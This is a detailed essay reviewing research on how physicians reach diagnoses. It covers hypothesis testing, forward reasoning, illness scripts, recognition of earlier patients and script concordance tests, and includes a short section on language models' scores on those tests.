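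This view is still common. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* that intuition supplies hypotheses even for novices, and that an older physician's advantage comes from thousands of past patients rather than from superior reasoning. But the opposite view also survives. *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists, Occupational Therapists* found hypothetico-deductive reasoning in 25 studies, more than any other model, and many of those studies described it as better suited to novices.

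The evaluation specialist Christine McGuire raised a different objection in 1985. Barrows and his co-author Robyn Tamblyn had written that the first diagnoses "pop" into a physician's head within moments of meeting the patient. McGuire doubted that ideas that arrive this way are hypotheses at all, and thought the process was closer to pattern matching. If she is right, the first step of hypothetico-deductive reasoning is case recognition, and deliberate reasoning begins only when the physician tests the diagnoses. That would also help explain why experts and students look so similar, since they test diagnoses in the same way but differ in what they can recognise.

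### Success on one case and the next

Success on one problem correlated only weakly with success on another, typically at 0.1 to 0.3, which also undermined the idea of a general skill. Elstein called this weak correlation content specificity, and later studies found it even among cases from a single specialty.

These correlations are weak. Suppose half of a group of physicians solve each of two cases. With a correlation of 0.2, 60% of those who solved the first case will solve the second, but so will 40% of those who failed the first. At 0.1, the figures are 55% and 45%. Knowing that a physician correctly diagnosed the breathless woman therefore helps only slightly in predicting whether the same physician will correctly diagnose a patient with a swollen knee.

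A standard formula from test theory, the Spearman-Brown formula, shows how many cases it takes to measure a physician's ability. If r is the correlation between two cases, the expected correlation between a physician's average on one set of k cases and on another set of the same size is:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Testers often aim for a reliability of about 0.8. That takes 36 cases when r is 0.1, 16 when r is 0.2, and nine or ten when r is 0.3. Norman concludes that examiners should use many short problems and check whether the answers are right, instead of closely studying how a student reasons through one or two.

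The low correlations rule out a general problem-solving skill strong enough to make a physician who diagnoses one disease well also diagnose others well. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found something similar outside medicine, where chess masters were mediocre at solving draughts problems. Some physicians are still better than others on average, as Eva acknowledges. Physicians might also share a common method, with all of them following the same steps and succeeding or failing according to what they know about each disease, as the comparison of students and experts also suggests.

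Barrows still believed that medical schools could teach the process. In 1980 he and Tamblyn published a popular book that recommended doing so, and he argued that more precise knowledge could even harm a student's reasoning by narrowing the range of hypotheses. McMaster introduced a curriculum along these lines between 1977 and 1984 and dropped it in 1993, after too many of its students failed the national medical examination. On its own, this is weak evidence against the approach, because many things affect an exam failure rate.

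However, research on teaching suggests the same conclusion. The review *How to improve the teaching of clinical reasoning* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2015) found that exercises meant to teach a way of thinking were largely ineffective, but it found some support for exercises that present a whole case and aim to build knowledge. Practice in testing hypotheses may still have some value. *Teaching clinical reasoning through hypothetico-deduction is (slightly) better than self-explanation* (Al Rumayyan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) found it somewhat more useful in tutorial groups than having students explain a case to themselves.

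Elstein had changed his mind by 2002, when he and Schwarz wrote that diagnostic accuracy depends less on strategy than on mastery of content, and that experienced physicians probably test hypotheses only in difficult cases.

### Seven cardiologists and an infected heart

By the 1980s most researchers had turned from studying the process of reasoning to studying the knowledge behind it. The best-known claim about the direction of reasoning comes from this period. In *Knowledge Based Solution Strategies in Medical Reasoning* (1986), Patel and Groen argued that physicians who get the diagnosis right reason forward, from findings to disease, which contradicted the earlier view that they start from a hypothesis.

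Seven cardiologists read a written case of acute bacterial endocarditis, a fast-moving infection of the heart's inner lining. They had to diagnose the patient and explain the pathophysiology, the disturbed processes in the body that caused the symptoms.

Patel and Groen then broke the text into propositions, which are single statements such as "the patient has a fever". They linked each cardiologist's propositions into a network showing what caused or implied what, and derived if-then rules from it that could reproduce the explanation, similar to the rules in programs such as MYCIN. They classed reasoning as forward if the rules led from facts in the case towards the diagnosis, and as backward if the cardiologist began with a suspected diagnosis and worked towards the facts.

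Purely forward rules could account for the explanations of the cardiologists who diagnosed the case accurately. These rules seemed to come from their prior knowledge, since the case didn't supply them. The cardiologists who diagnosed it inaccurately tended to mix forward and backward reasoning. They worked from a broad hypothesis to the facts of the case, or produced rules irrelevant to it.

The study had only seven participants, all specialists. It shows a difference between specialists who solved one case and those who didn't, not between experts and beginners. The claim has since become much broader. *Data-Driven Hypothesis Generation in Clinical Research*, a 2024 paper, credits Patel's group with confirming the link between forward reasoning and accuracy among cardiologists, psychiatrists and surgeons, and repeats that experts reason from data while novices reason from hypotheses.

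Differences in the task may explain part of the conflict with the Michigan State and McMaster studies. A simulated patient reveals only what the physician asks about, so the physician needs some idea of what to look for. A written case already includes the findings, so physicians have less need for hypotheses and less reason to mention any they form.

In other think-aloud studies in the same tradition, some participants switched between forward and backward reasoning, and used backward reasoning to explain unfamiliar or uncertain parts of a case. A physician may therefore reason forward through the easy part of a case and backward through the rest, which makes it hard to classify their reasoning on the whole case as one or the other.

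### Why experts mention less science

Patel and Groen also found that experts gave more coherent explanations than relative novices, used the data more selectively and drew more inferences, but cited less basic science. Henk Schmidt, a psychologist in the Netherlands, reached a similar conclusion with similar methods. It was odd that experts cited less basic science, because medical schools spend years teaching the biology of disease on the assumption that physicians will use it.

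Researchers also expected expert physicians to remember patients' details the way chess masters remember positions. A master who sees a typical mid-game position for five seconds can recall where about 80% of the pieces stood. Most attempts to show a similar effect in physicians failed. *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) reported that people at intermediate levels of training remembered more of a case than either novices or experts. The difference disappeared when the researchers shortened the time for studying the case.

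Schmidt and Boshuizen's explanation is knowledge encapsulation. With experience, a physician learns to use a single clinical concept in place of a long chain of mechanisms. A student might explain the woman's chest pain step by step, from the blocked artery through the dying tissue to the irritated lining of the lung. An experienced physician attributes the pain directly to a "pulmonary infarct", a patch of dead lung tissue, but can still recall the steps if needed.

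This would explain both puzzles. Experts mention less biology because one term now replaces several sentences. Intermediates still go through the steps, so they process and remember more of the details, provided they have enough time.

The theory predicts that experts unpack their knowledge when a case is hard, and some evidence supports this. Norman describes an experiment with very difficult kidney cases in which expert nephrologists used far more basic science than novices and were much more successful. Usually, he suggests, an expert is like someone who has memorised 14 × 14 and doesn't need the rules for working it out.

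A competing explanation is that medical schools teach biology and clinical practice separately and students never connect the two. Patel, Groen and Norman found that students from a traditional programme didn't use basic science when solving clinical cases, while students from a problem-based programme did. However, the problem-based students were less accurate. Norman also doubts that the first two years of medical school could shape how someone reasons for a whole career.

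A later memory experiment counts against part of the theory. In *Expert-Novice Differences in Memory*, Eva, Norman and colleagues (2002) had students, residents (physicians in specialist training) and internists read and diagnose cases, then tested what they could recall unaided, what they could recall with cues, and which details they could recognise. If the internists had stored the details in packed form, the cues and the recognition test should have helped them retrieve those details. But the students consistently did better on the tests, which suggests that the internists had never taken in the details as fully and had read each case more as a whole.

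That result concerns memory for patients, whereas the kidney experiment concerns knowledge of mechanisms. Physicians could well condense their knowledge of biology as Schmidt and Boshuizen describe without storing a condensed record of every patient.

### Explaining a case after solving it

In *Forward Reasoning as a Hallmark of Expertise in Medicine* (2002), Eva, Norman and Lee Brooks criticised the claim that forward reasoning is a mark of expertise. According to Norman's later summary, they argued that this link was probably a by-product of how the researchers had collected their data.

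One problem is that the researchers drew their conclusions from explanations they asked for afterwards. A physician who already has the answer can explain it by working forward from the findings, as a textbook does. One who is still unsure has to try out a diagnosis and see how much it explains, which looks like backward reasoning when written down. A physician who recognised the woman's clot immediately could truthfully write afterwards that the sudden onset, pain and blood together indicated one, and that explanation would go from findings to diagnosis however the physician had reached it.

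Another problem is that the study was observational. Patel and Groen found that accurate diagnoses and forward explanations occurred together, but they did not control the direction in which anyone reasoned. Forward reasoning might lead to the right diagnosis, having the right diagnosis might lead to a forward explanation, or something else, such as knowing a great deal about endocarditis, might produce both.

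Even the direction of reasoning can be hard to code. Norman's example of forward reasoning is that a patient has crushing chest pain spreading down the left arm, so a heart attack is likely. His example of backward reasoning is that it could be a heart attack because the pain is crushing. Both link the same finding to the same disease, and they differ mainly in which comes first. People often state a conclusion first when they are unsure of it and want to justify it, so a coder may partly be measuring the speaker's confidence.

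This evidence shows that the cardiologists' explanations fit either forward or backward reasoning, not that they reasoned backward. Eva thinks that novices and experts both reason in both directions, with early hypotheses affecting how a physician sees the patient and the results of testing changing the hypotheses.

### Reading heart tracings in two directions

Researchers can address the question of cause by telling people which way to reason. Norman, Brooks and colleagues did this in *The Benefit of Diagnostic Hypotheses in Clinical Reasoning* (1999), three years before the critique. They asked psychology undergraduates to diagnose electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity).

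One group worked forward, collecting all the features of a tracing and then combining them into a diagnosis with rules the researchers had given them. The other group worked backward, first trying to reach a diagnosis and then looking for features that supported it.

In the first experiment the forward group got 41.9% of the diagnoses right and the backward group 61.3%. The comparison was a little unfair, because the researchers took the tracing away from the forward group once they had listed its features. In a second experiment the forward group kept the tracing and got 49.4% right, but the backward group still did better, at 61.9%. Losing the tracing seems to explain a little over a third of the original gap.

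A hypothesis probably helps a beginner by showing where to look. A tracing has many small bumps and dips, and someone who has to list them all can't easily tell which ones matter. Eva writes that students who received purely analytic instructions found themselves "awash in a virtual torrent of clinical features". A person who expects a feature may also see it when it isn't there or ignore one that doesn't fit, but in these experiments the benefit of having a hypothesis outweighed that risk.

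The participants were beginners reading pictures, so the results can't show how cardiologists reason about a written case. Cardiologists might have reliable forward rules that undergraduates lack. But working forward led these beginners to make more mistakes. This undermines the advice that seemed to follow from Patel and Groen, which was to teach students to reason forward because successful experts do.

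The 1999 paper calls the more successful strategy "holistic, backward reasoning", while Norman's later review calls it a combined approach that begins with backward reasoning. An undergraduate who guesses the diagnosis from the whole tracing is relying partly on its resemblance to earlier examples, which is case recognition. Checking the features afterwards is hypothesis testing. The experiment therefore compared forward chaining with a mixture of two other strategies, and it can't show how much each contributed.

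### What is left of forward chaining

There is no longer good evidence that forward reasoning is the mark of an expert. *Clinical Reasoning in Veterinary Ophthalmology*, a 2026 review that favours reasoning from mechanisms, cites Patel and Groen's result but treats forward reasoning as one useful strategy among several. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from two Canadian groups, Patel's at McGill and Norman's at McMaster, and neither group tested whether practising physicians become more accurate when they reason forward.

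People can at least reason forward, from findings to a diagnosis. The undergraduates who listed features and then applied rules were instructed to work in that direction, so we don't have to infer it from their later explanations. Physicians may work in a similar way when laboratory results suggest no diagnosis and they have to reason out what could have produced them. The expert nephrologists' heavy use of basic science would fit this, although citing a mechanism doesn't show whether someone reasoned from the findings to the disease or from the disease to the findings.

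Forward chaining is hardest to identify in experts, who were supposed to use it most. An expert who has combined several mechanisms into one concept may go from crushing chest pain to a diagnosis of heart attack in a single step. That fits the definition of forward chaining, because a rule leads from a finding to a diagnosis, but it also fits case recognition. If coders required at least one intermediate step before calling an explanation forward chaining, they would misclassify some experts who had reasoned through every step as having recognised the case, because experts often skip steps when they explain their reasoning.

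## Recognising a patient from earlier patients, 1990s and 2000s

Eva demonstrates case recognition by printing the same case, a breathless woman, twice. A reader with no medical training can't diagnose her the first time. When the same description reappears two pages later, the reader can suggest pneumonia or a clot, because the essay has discussed both in between. The reader does this by remembering the woman, without working anything out from her symptoms.

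No two patients are exactly alike, so a theory of case recognition has to explain what a physician remembers and how a new patient can match that memory. Medical researchers borrowed two main answers from psychology.

### Individual patients or a general picture

According to exemplar theory, physicians remember individual cases, such as a patient who had a clot after a long flight, and unconsciously retrieve one that resembles the new patient's. The psychologist Lee Brooks proposed a general theory of this kind in 1978, and he and Norman later tested it on physicians at McMaster.

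According to script theory, physicians remember each disease as an organised picture of a typical case. Howard Barrows and Paul Feltovich called this picture an illness script in 1987. The script for a lung clot would cover who gets one (someone who has had surgery or spent days in bed), what goes wrong (a clot forms in the leg and travels to the lung) and how it presents (sudden breathlessness and pain on breathing in).

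Scripts are much like prototypes, the averaged mental pictures that some psychologists think people use to sort things into categories. People are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that an ostrich is. Young (2009), in *The Role Of Familiarity Of Context And Features In A Medical Diagnosis*, describes a similar effect in medicine, where people asked to recall the diseases of an organ system name the typical ones first. But she points out that exemplar theory explains this equally well. Most of the birds a person has seen look more like a robin than an ostrich, so robin-like memories are easier to find.

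The theories differ more clearly over atypical patients. Suppose a 30-year-old man with a lung clot has fainted but has no other symptoms, such as chest pain or bloody sputum. He matches the script poorly, so script theory predicts that most physicians will find him difficult to diagnose. Exemplar theory predicts that a physician who once treated a young man who fainted from a clot may think of a clot immediately, while a colleague with the same training but no such patient may not. Unlike script theory, it also predicts that a physician may misdiagnose typical pneumonia as a clot because the patient happens to resemble an earlier one who had a clot.

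Physicians may well use both general knowledge of disease and memories of earlier patients. In 1990 Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen proposed that physicians first learn disease mechanisms, then illness scripts, and then add exemplars, which are memories of their own patients. The proposal left open how much each contributes to an expert's diagnosis.

### Skin diseases

In *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) had residents and general practitioners diagnose skin diseases after seeing earlier cases. An earlier case helped them more with a new case that looked like it than with a different-looking case of the same disease. If the earlier case had only reminded them of the disease, it should have helped equally with both. The answer options always included the correct diagnosis, so failure to think of the disease's name can't explain why participants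 did worse on the different-looking cases. The similarity effect also appeared when the test came two weeks after the earlier case.

Brooks and colleagues also varied how participants had to work, from giving a quick first impression to arguing for several alternatives before choosing one. Similarity to an earlier patient had much the same effect either way. A judge who heard a physician argue for one diagnosis after another would probably score this as hypothetico-deductive reasoning and miss the earlier patient's influence.

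Two further studies separated similarity from typicality. Glenn Regehr and colleagues tested residents in 1994, and Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman tested 12 preclinical medical students in 2001. Ark (2005) explains their shared design in *The pedagogical value of adopting multifaceted approaches to diagnostic reasoning*. A typical case had more of the disease's characteristic features, while a similar case closely resembled one the participant had already seen. The researchers chose slides so that a case could be typical, similar, both or neither. They told participants either to look quickly and choose whatever came to mind, or to identify the features first.

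Participants in both studies were more accurate on typical cases and on similar ones, so they seem to have used general knowledge of each disease as well as individual examples. The students also did better when they relied on similarity, especially with atypical cases, as exemplar theory would predict. However, Ark reports no overall difference in accuracy between the two instructions in either study, so the benefit to students was probably limited, and it is uncertain because there were only 12 students.

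Norman writes that similarity to earlier cases raised accuracy by about 40% for residents and 28% to 44% for students, but doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If residents got half of the dissimilar cases right, a gain of 40 percentage points would take them to 90% on the similar ones, while a relative gain of 40% would take them to 70%.

The relative reading seems more likely, because the McMaster researchers reported other results that way. In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1988), general practitioners diagnosed a mixture of new slides and slides they had seen once, at least four weeks earlier. They misdiagnosed 46% of the new typical slides and 31% of the old ones. For atypical slides, the error rates were 60% and 48%. The paper reports a reduction of 20% to 30%, which is about right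 as a relative change, but the absolute differences are 15 and 12 percentage points.

The same paper describes a result that neither theory easily explains. Six residents, six general practitioners and six dermatologists diagnosed 100 slides of 20 common skin conditions, and got 44%, 33% and 14.5% of them wrong, respectively. At every level, they made about two errors on typical slides for every three on the same number of atypical ones. This works out to error rates of roughly 34% and 51% for the residents, and 11% and 17% for the dermatologists. If physicians became experts by learning the characteristic features of each disease, they should stop making mistakes on typical cases first.

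A simple exemplar theory has the same difficulty, because dermatologists should remember far more typical cases than atypical ones. Norman and colleagues suggested that which earlier cases a physician remembers depends on context, such as the location of a rash or the patient's appearance. This could explain the result, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a physician misses a diagnosis despite having seen a similar patient, a defender of the theory can always say that the context didn't bring that patient to mind. Young also notes that researchers have done little to define how similar two cases have to be.

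### The 55-year-old banker

If physicians retrieve earlier cases by context, they should sometimes retrieve the wrong one because of a detail unrelated to the disease. Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999), in *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation*, tested this with 27 family medicine residents and 41 medical students. The participants first studied heart tracings, each with a description of a patient. For example, half of the residents saw a tracing of a heart attack from a 55-year-old banker, while the other half saw one from an 80-year-old woman.

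All of them later saw a new tracing from a 55-year-old banker, who had left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The researchers had chosen test tracings that could plausibly show either of two diagnoses. Residents diagnosed 46% of the test tracings correctly when they had not seen a similar patient, and 23% when they had seen one with the other diagnosis. The paper calls this a 50% loss of accuracy, again a relative figure.

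The misleading details were irrelevant to the diagnosis. If the two patients had shared a symptom, such as pain spreading down the left arm, a resident might have relied on it deliberately and been able to defend doing so. But no physician would defend diagnosing a heart attack because the patient works in a bank, so the residents would presumably have ignored this detail if they had known it was influencing them. Norman therefore concludes that the residents probably could not reflect on the process.

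Age and sex are relevant to heart disease, but they can't explain the drop in accuracy. Every resident saw the same banker in the test, so his age and sex were equally good evidence for both groups, which differed only in the patient they had seen earlier. Some residents may have consciously remembered the first banker and taken the resemblance as a hint, and the drop in accuracy alone can't rule this out.

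The earlier patients made no difference to the students' accuracy, perhaps because the students relied more on the rules they had just learned or remembered less about each patient. But earlier patients can influence beginners too. Young, Brooks and Norman (2011) taught novices to make simplified psychiatric diagnoses and then gave them written cases whose symptoms supported two diagnoses. When a new patient resembled one from the training in personal details such as age, job and family situation, the novices leaned towards the earlier patient's diagnosis.

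They also reported more of the relevant symptoms in support of that diagnosis than of the alternative. Their reasons would have looked like a sensible list of symptoms to any reader, although the patient's identity had affected both the diagnosis and the list.

Recognition can also affect how people apply a rule. In other experiments for her thesis, Young taught novices diagnostic rules that required a minimum number of symptoms and gave each symptom equal weight. The novices still gave more weight to a symptom when the patient described it in familiar words, even when they had to identify at least three relevant symptoms before making a diagnosis. A physician following a chart may have the same problem when deciding whether a patient's "my chest feels squeezed in a vice" counts as the chart's "crushing chest pain".

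### Recently seen cases

Physicians often see a patient who resembles someone they recently diagnosed. In 2010 the physician and education researcher Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues in the Netherlands tested whether this resemblance misleads them. Thirty-six internal medicine residents, half in their first year and half in their second, read six written cases and rated how likely the diagnosis given with each was to be right. The residents then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which looked like earlier cases but had different diagnoses.

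The second-year residents scored about 1.6 out of 4 on the lookalikes and 2.2 out of 4 on the other cases. The first-year residents didn't do worse on the lookalikes. As in the banker experiment, earlier cases misled only the more experienced group, perhaps because its members relied more on recognition.

The residents then reconsidered the lookalikes using a fixed procedure for deliberate reflection. They listed the findings that supported their first diagnosis, those that counted against it and those they would have expected but didn't find, and then did the same for alternatives. Their accuracy improved. The study had no group that reread the cases without the procedure, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second look and more time. Eva reports a related result, in which telling people to list the evidence in a case eliminated the bias from a suggested diagnosis, though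 it was important that they did this close to the moment of diagnosis.

### How far to trust a quick diagnosis

Case recognition is fast. In the 1988 study, dermatologists spent an average of 7.7 seconds on slides they diagnosed correctly and 17.5 seconds on those they got wrong. The residents spent 9.0 and 12.2 seconds. This makes it unlikely that most errors came from rushing. The longer times don't show that slowing down is harmful, because difficult slides take longer and are easier to get wrong.

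Physicians who diagnose this way typically err by thinking of the wrong earlier patient. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that experts still made mistakes on slides that residents found relatively easy, and attributed these errors to unintended confusion with similar examples. Norman and Brooks reported in 1997 that dermatologists could predict only 11% to 60% of their colleagues' errors. This would be expected if each relied on different patients. This unpredictability also makes the errors hard to prevent, because a warning about one physician's likely mistakes may not help another.

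A wrong first impression can also change what the physician sees next. In a study Norman and Brooks describe, researchers attached a standard history suggesting disease to the bag that held a patient's X-rays. Readers then saw about 50% more signs of disease, even on normal films. So testing a hypothesis is not a fully independent check on recognition. A physician who has already thought of a clot may be more inclined to see a calf as slightly swollen.

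These experiments show how recognition goes wrong but not how often it does so in ordinary practice, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous tracings and misleading lookalikes. A patient who resembles an earlier one often does have the same disease. For common problems in a physician's own field, recognition is probably accurate enough that working through every alternative adds little. It is much less useful for rare diseases, which the physician may never have seen.

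Some teachers warn students against relying on recognition because students have seen so few patients. Eva replies that, in comparisons, students taught to trust similarity have been at least as accurate as those taught to analyse features. Kulatunga-Moruzi found that using similarity first and then rules improved accuracy.

Most of this evidence comes from McMaster. Norman, Young and Brooks (2007), in *Non-analytical models of clinical reasoning*, concluded that diagnosis depends partly on similarity to earlier patients at every level of expertise, from novice to subspecialist, but they reviewed mainly their own group's studies. Mamede's experiment supports their view that recent cases can cause errors, but it doesn't show whether the residents were recalling a particular patient or a disease they had just been thinking about.

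### Measuring scripts

Illness scripts also led to a new kind of examination. Someone with a good script for a disease should know how a new finding affects the likelihood of that disease. In the late 1990s Bernard Charlin, a physician in Montreal, and his colleagues introduced the script concordance test to measure this.

In an example from *The Reliability and Validity of a Paediatric Script Concordance Test* (Lemay, Donnon and Charlin, 2010), a 7-year-old boy has had a cough and a runny nose for two weeks, and a mild fever and headaches at the front of his head for five days. His examination is unremarkable. The candidate is asked to imagine considering sinusitis (a sinus infection) and then finding that a sinus X-ray is normal. The candidate rates how this finding affects the likelihood of sinusitis, on a scale from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (no change) to +2 (certain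 or almost certain).

The test has no single correct answer. The examiners first give it to a panel of experienced physicians, and candidates earn marks for agreeing with the panel. In one example from Lemay and colleagues, six of 11 paediatricians chose −1, three chose −2 and two chose 0. A candidate who chose −1 got a full mark, one who chose −2 got 3/11 of a mark, and one who chose 0 got 2/11.

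On the 40-item test, 53 medical students averaged 18.3 marks, 42 paediatric residents averaged 21.6 and the 11 paediatricians averaged 32.0. The paediatricians were bound to do well because they were the panel whose answers had determined the marks, so their score is not good evidence that the test measures expertise. The difference between students and residents is more informative, but residents in their first, second and third years scored about the same.

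An answer on this scale expresses how strongly a finding counts for or against a disease, so it is a rough version of a likelihood ratio. But answers are scored against physicians' opinions rather than counts of patients. Daniel Morgan's survey found that practitioners greatly overestimated the probability of disease after a positive stress test. If a panel made the same mistake, a candidate whose answer followed the research would lose marks.

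Despite the test's name, the score also can't show whether a candidate used a script. A candidate might choose −1 for the boy because the X-ray result doesn't fit a script for sinusitis, or because they remember another child, know the X-ray's error rates or reason from how an infection changes the sinuses.

### Language models on the same test

In 2025 McCoy and colleagues collected 750 script concordance items from ten datasets and gave them to ten language models. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). The models did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams. The PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results:

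| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Models trained to reason at length before answering matched or beat the students on several of the exams, but they did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They chose the ends of the scale too often. If the boy's X-ray should make sinusitis somewhat less likely, for example, such a model might treat sinusitis as ruled out. The models also changed the likelihood of a diagnosis when a new finding should have left it unchanged.

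Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring. In the example with 11 paediatricians, a candidate who chose −2 would agree with most of them about the direction of the change but still lose almost three-quarters of the mark. A candidate who chose 0 when the panel preferred −1 would lose even more. A total score therefore doesn't show whether a model misunderstands a finding or understands its direction but exaggerates its strength. The pattern of extreme answers suggests that exaggeration was at least part of the problem.

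The PcMED Project suggests that training models to explain their thinking step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, also notes the surprising result that o1-preview, a reasoning model, did worse than GPT-4o, which had no such training. But o3, the best model, was also a reasoning model. The models differed in many other ways, so the scores don't show that reasoning training caused the overconfidence.

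All of these models are from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Somewhat newer models showed a related weakness in another test, published in 2026 by the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest overall scores, at 78%. The researchers found that the models were good at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the data, but struggled at the start of a case, when a physician has little information and has to keep several possibilities open.

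## How experience and uncertainty change the strategy, from 2003

Early researchers found that students and specialists test hypotheses in much the same way, which left open what changes as a physician gains experience. In *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise*, Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen (1990) argued that physicians come to use a different kind of knowledge rather than become better at reasoning. Physicians start with disease mechanisms, then rely on illness scripts, and finally also use memories of their own patients.

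A second-year student might work out the breathless woman's diagnosis from what a blocked artery does to the lung. A junior doctor might match her to a script for lung clots, and a senior physician might remember a similar patient. Under the theory, the senior physician can return to scripts or mechanisms when no earlier patient comes to mind. Norman notes that this was a conjecture in 1990, with no evidence yet.

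Mechanisms suit forward chaining, while scripts and remembered patients suit case recognition, so the theory seems to predict that physicians move from forward chaining to case recognition as they gain experience. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013) describes a different order, which other Calgary researchers share. In this order, beginners test hypotheses rather than chain forward, more experienced learners use schemes (learned trees of causes), and specialists mostly recognise cases, as in the theory.

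### What happens to the mechanisms

In *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992) had people think aloud while diagnosing a case of acute pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) and then explain the case. Family physicians and students with clinical experience mentioned less biology than other students while diagnosing but more when explaining, so they had not lost the knowledge. A coder who read only the explanations would conclude that the family physicians had reasoned from mechanisms, the opposite of what the coder would conclude from the think-aloud transcripts alone.

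In *The Contribution of Analytic Information Processing to Diagnostic Performance in Medicine*, McLaughlin (2007) studied 19 kidney specialists and 13 first-year students at Calgary. They thought aloud while diagnosing four patients with abnormal salt or acid levels in the blood. Two coders recorded whether each person had used at least one biological concept relevant to the case, such as how dilute the urine was. The coders' agreement (kappa) was 0.83.

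One patient was a young woman with constant thirst and low sodium. One participant reasoned that her blood and urine were both too dilute, so she must be drinking too much water. Another thought of the same correct diagnosis immediately, remarking that the list of possible answers was very short.

The specialists used a relevant concept in 82% of cases and the students in 85%, so the specialists had not given up reasoning about biology. But the students depended on it much more:

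| | Used a relevant concept | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 56 of 62 right (90%) | 10 of 14 right (71%) |
| Students | 32 of 44 right (73%) | 1 of 8 right (13%) |

The difference among specialists could easily be due to chance. The difference among students is very large, but it depends on only eight answers that used no relevant concept. Specialists may recognise a salt problem without reasoning through it, while students seem to have little to go on besides reasoning. The students who said nothing about biology may also have been the ones who didn't know any, in which case thinking harder would not have helped them.

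Specialists don't always use less biology than beginners. McLaughlin describes studies of heart tracings and chest X-rays in which people with more expertise used more biology. So the 1990 theory fits some fields better than others, and a coder can't infer a physician's level of experience from how much biology the physician mentions.

### Which strategy goes with the right answer

*Diagnostic reasoning strategies and diagnostic success* (Coderre, Mandin and colleagues, 2003) tested whether a physician's reasoning strategy predicts a correct diagnosis. Experts and non-experts in gastroenterology thought aloud about cases with four kinds of complaint. Their odds of a correct diagnosis were significantly higher when they used pattern recognition or a scheme than when they used hypothetico-deductive reasoning. Experts also did better than non-experts, and some complaints were harder to diagnose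 than others. The researchers concluded that medical schools should teach schemes.

The same group's 2004 study of gastroenterologists and final-year students shows how often each group used each strategy, out of 160 answers per group:

| Strategy | Specialists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | 84 (53%) | 37 (23%) |
| Scheme-inductive | 66 (41%) | 54 (34%) |
| Hypothetico-deductive | 10 (6%) | 69 (43%) |

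Coderre and colleagues wrote that the specialists' odds of using one of the first two strategies were about three times the students' odds, but their counts give a ratio of about 11. The specialists' odds were 150 to 10, or 15, and the students' were 91 to 69, or about 1.3. The published odds ratios also include negative numbers, but an odds ratio can't be negative. The researchers probably printed the logarithms by mistake, in which case their 2.69 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 15, adjusted for the type of question.

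Specialists' and students' reasoning clearly received different labels. It is much less clear that the strategy itself improved accuracy, because knowing a disease well makes a person more likely both to recognise it and to diagnose it correctly.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose people answer 100 questions about diseases they know well, using recognition for 80 and hypothesis testing for the other 20. They then answer 100 questions about diseases they know poorly, using recognition for 20 and hypothesis testing for 80. Suppose also that they get 90% of the familiar diseases and 30% of the unfamiliar ones right, whichever strategy they use. Overall, recognition will have a success rate of 78% and hypothesis testing a rate of 42%. The odds of success are almost five times higher with recognition, even though the choice of strategy has no effect on accuracy.

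The 2003 analysis accounted for expertise and the type of complaint, but this doesn't remove the problem. Because of content specificity, a good gastroenterologist may know one cause of diarrhoea much better than another, so the researchers would have needed to measure how well each person knew each disease. Norman's objection to the idea that experts diagnose from remembered probabilities applies here too, since people who can solve a problem probably know more about it in every way.

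The coding rules may have strengthened the link between the scheme label and correct answers. In the 2004 study, the judges gave the label only for a "well-structured and accurate scheme", so someone who worked through a tree of causes but got the tree wrong could not receive it. If the judges applied the same rule in 2003, the label partly measured whether people knew the subject, and we would expect it to go with correct answers. McLaughlin, citing Norman and Eva's 2003 reply to the study, also considers think-aloud protocols unreliable for distinguishing between reasoning from hypotheses and reasoning from data.

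### A habit of the person or a response to the case

Coderre and colleagues suggested in 2004 that a physician's strategy may be a trait, so that the physician uses the same one on every diagnostic question. Eva, by contrast, thinks the best mix of strategies depends on the setting, the patients the physician has seen recently and the physician's experience.

The 2004 counts fit Eva's view better. The 20 specialists used pattern recognition for 28 of their 40 answers about nausea and vomiting, but for only 12 of 40 about difficulty swallowing, where they mostly used schemes. The students changed strategy even between two questions on the same complaint. Twelve of the 20 students tested hypotheses on one nausea question, but only four did on the other, where 15 used pattern recognition. The researchers had tried to make the two questions equally long and difficult. One offered five possible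 answers and the other more than ten, but the number of options had no significant effect on strategy across the whole test.

A few details in a patient's history can therefore change the label given to a physician's strategy. Describing a physician's usual strategy requires many cases, just as measuring accuracy does.

Different specialties can also give opposite results. In *Problem-solving strategies in psychiatry*, Gabriel and Violato (2013) asked five experienced psychiatrists and four medical students on hospital placements to diagnose one patient with both a psychiatric and a physical illness. The psychiatrists were faster and more accurate and considered fewer alternatives, but they used hypothetico-deductive reasoning *more* often than the students. A study of nine people and one patient is weak evidence about psychiatry in general, but it is enough to show that hypothesis testing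 isn't a reliable sign of a beginner.

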